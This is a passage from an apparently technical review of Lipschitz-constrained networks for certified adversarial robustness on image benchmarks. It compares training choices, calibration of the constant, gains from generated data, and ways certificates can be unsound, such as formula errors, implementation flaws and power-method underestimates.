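| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 | Margin needed to certify 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | none | unknown |
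| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.0% | 61.9% | none | unknown |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% | 0.2 |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% | 0.8 |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 3.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% | 6.4 |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% | 25.6 |

The L = 32 network and the adversarially trained network have almost the same clean accuracy, but the adversarially trained one is 20 points more accurate under attack. None of the constrained networks matches it. In this experiment, getting a proof meant giving up both clean accuracy and measured robustness. The L = 4 network has the highest certified accuracy in the table, but its clean accuracy is almost 15 points below the ordinary network's.

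### Choosing L

The table also shows why many researchers no longer train with L fixed at 1. Suppose two images of different classes are 2 apart. With L = 1, the margin can fall by at most 2.83 between them. If the network splits this evenly, each image gets a margin of 1.41 and the correct class has a probability of only 80%. The loss never gets close to zero, so training keeps pushing up margins that are already positive instead of concentrating on images the network still misclassifies.

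With L = 32, the network can easily reach a margin of 5, where the loss is below 0.01 and a larger margin would reduce it very little. But that margin certifies a radius of only 0.11, compared with 3.5 if L were 1. At L = 128, an image needs a margin of 25.6 for a certificate at 36/255, and raising the margin that far hardly lowers the cross-entropy.

Many designers keep L at 1 and divide the logits by a temperature τ in the loss. This has the same effect as training with a constant of 1/τ, so raising τ favors robustness over clean accuracy. The offset from Lipschitz-margin training also controls this tradeoff, because it directly requires larger margins.

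Chiron and colleagues choose L by calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. After each pass through the data, their method, LiST, finds the temperature T that best corrects the network's confidence on images held out from training. It then divides L by T, which tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary training and 23.0 for L = 1.

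LiST had 86.6% clean accuracy, 43.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 34.5% certified accuracy. The certified figure is doubtful, because the fixed network with L = 32 had 30.8% and a larger L should lower certified accuracy. In another table, Chiron and colleagues report about 25.8% for LiST on the same dataset. With an offset of 3, LiST reached 63.1% certified accuracy and 53.0% under AutoAttack, but clean accuracy fell to 76.9%. Calibration removes the need to search for L, but Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason to expect the calibrated network to be the most robust.

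### What extra data buys

LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results show that larger constrained networks can overfit. Without generated images, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding images generated by a diffusion model raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%.

Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Generated images seem to help less. When Lai and colleagues added 4 million of them to the 50,000 real ones, a little over six doublings, BRONet's certified accuracy rose by 7.7 points at a radius of 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255, or between 1 and 2 points per doubling. On ImageNet, 2 million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 37.6% to 40.7%, slightly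 above that of a LipNeXt that had more than ten times as many parameters but was trained without generated images.

Adversarial training also has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues report that the network that leads RobustBench on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of about 74%, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. A scaling law from the same study predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that closing the remaining gap would take about 10³⁰ operations.

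### Loose bounds, attention and unsound certifiers

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can overstate the constant of the whole network, even when each layer's constant is exact. The network with L = 128 classified 32.8% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 0.5, but its bound certified only 0.8% at less than a third of that distance. Part of this gap may come from attacks that missed adversarial examples, but much of it probably arises because the bound is far above the network's slopes near the images. Orthogonal weights and norm-preserving activations make the bound tighter. Computing the exact constant of a general network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large networks.

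Attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. They replace each part of the input, called a token, with a weighted average of all tokens, and the weights depend on products of tokens. If there are two tokens, the single numbers a and b, and the weights for the first output are the softmax of a·a and a·b, then the slope of this output with respect to a is ½ + b²/4 at a = 0. The slope is 25.5 when b is 10 and about 2,500 when b is 100, so no single L covers all inputs. Researchers have made the constant finite by replacing the products with squared distances, but it grows with the number of tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

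A certificate can also be wrong because of an error in the formula. For l-infinity perturbations, Anil and colleagues give the condition margin > Lε/2. But if each logit can change by Lε, the correct logit can fall by that amount while another rises by the same amount, so the condition should be margin > 2Lε. The printed condition would certify a radius four times too large.

Software introduces further errors. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although a larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that distance. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier and used a program verifier to prove it correct.

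Many certifiers also estimate spectral norms with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. For the matrix diag(2, 1) and a starting vector of (0.1, 0.995), the first estimate is 1.015 instead of 2. A margin of 2 would then appear to certify a radius of 1.39, when the correct radius is 0.71. More steps shrink the error, but stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching the norm from above, so stopping early gives a smaller radius that is still valid.

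Low-precision arithmetic raises a similar concern for LipNeXt, which trains with 16-bit numbers that have a rounding error of up to 0.4%. If rounding made each of 64 layers stretch its input by 0.4%, the network's constant would be 1.29 instead of 1, and its certificates would be 29% too large. Rounding errors are unlikely to compound this much, but a guarantee has to hold even if they do.
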